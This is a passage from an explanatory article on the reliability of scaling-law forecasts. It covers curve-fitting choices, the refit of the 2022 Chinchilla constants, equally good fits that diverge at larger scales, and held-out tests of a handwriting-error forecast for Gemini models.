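| 13 billion | 13 | 25% |
| 30 billion | 6 | 15% |

The OLMo forecast covered a sevenfold increase in parameters, slightly more than the OPT forecast in the last row, but its error was less than a fifteenth as large. The size of the extrapolation alone does not explain this difference. A forecaster who reuses constants from one model family is also assuming that the new family resembles it.

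### How the fitting method changes the answer

Two researchers can fit different curves to the same training results. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provided the analysis code. Most papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law stays accurate.

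Li and colleagues then fitted the 2022 formula to three sets of training runs while changing one decision at a time. Several ordinary choices moved the result:

- They removed every model trained on more than 18 tokens per parameter. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the fitted law then recommended fewer than 18. When they instead kept only models with at least 22, it recommended more than 22.
- They left out models with more than about 100 million parameters, and the recommended ratio of data to parameters shifted sharply.
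- They used one learning rate for every model instead of finding the best one for each size. Depending on which rate they chose, the fitted laws varied dramatically.
- They changed the values from which the fitting program began its search. Starting from DeepMind's published constants, the program returned almost the same constants, even though a wider search found a closer fit.

The first result is especially awkward for extrapolation, because the range of models the researchers had chosen to train largely determined the answer.

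### The correction to the 2022 scaling law

The best-known scaling law has needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication, researchers at Epoch AI recovered data for 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs by reading the positions and colors of the points in a published chart. They set aside five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

| | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
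|---|---|---|
| E (loss of a perfect predictor) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α (parameters) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β (tokens) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss, 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |

The last two rows apply both versions to Chinchilla and to a model of the same size trained on far more data. The two predictions for Chinchilla are close, but the published constants predict that the extra data will lower loss by 0.08, while the refitted ones predict about half that.

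One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the combined error so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. The other was that they rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

Stopping early also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval 0.001 wide for the exponent describing how fast parameters should grow with compute. The replication's 80% interval was about 0.05 wide. An interval as narrow as 0.001 would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the chart and obtained an interval 0.045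 wide.

The main conclusion of 2022 still holds. The refitted constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the results of the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. The published constants had implied about 70. The error went unnoticed partly because the other two methods gave the right ratio. A forecaster with only one method and a handful of models would have no other estimates to protect against such an error.

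### Different curves that fit equally well

Even with a correct fitting program, the forecast may remain uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard method to fit the 2022 formula to four published series of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei took curves that fit each series of models equally well and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest model in the series. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the series. Some of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best possible fit. But in an artificial example where they could prove that two curves were both within 1% of the best fit, the estimates still differed by a factor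 of 75.

Several combinations of constants can produce nearly the same curve over the fitted range, because a change in one can offset a change in another. For example, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper decline can look much like one with a lower floor and a gentler decline. The curves separate only at larger scales, where there are no data yet.

The disagreement is smaller when measured in loss than in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. That uncertainty might be acceptable for forecasting loss, but it could cause large errors in deciding how much computing power to buy or in forecasting a task that models begin to master at a certain loss.

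### What a sound forecast would state

A forecast for handwriting should begin with what an outsider can know about how the model was built and tested: the developer and product line, the prompt, the thinking limit and the scoring rule. The forecaster should also say beforehand which release will count as the next generation.

A forecaster should report the range of models used and how far beyond that range the new model lies. If the models' compute is unknown, the forecaster should state that the horizontal axis is only a count of releases. The forecast should also include an interval that reflects other reasonable curves and choices of data as well as the scatter around one line.

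The error floor needs separate evidence. For instance, two people could transcribe the same pages independently, and the differences between their transcriptions would show how much of the text is open to interpretation.

Finally, the forecaster should test the method on a model left out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check that a scaling law holds in their own setting. The Gemini scores allow two small tests of this kind, each comparing the method's forecast with the assumption that the new model will score the same as the last one.

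| Model left out | Trend's forecast | Forecast of no change | Actual strict WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1% | 11% | 4.42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 4.42% | 5.59% |

The trend was much closer for Gemini 3 Pro, and the assumption of no change was closer for Gemini 3.1 Pro.
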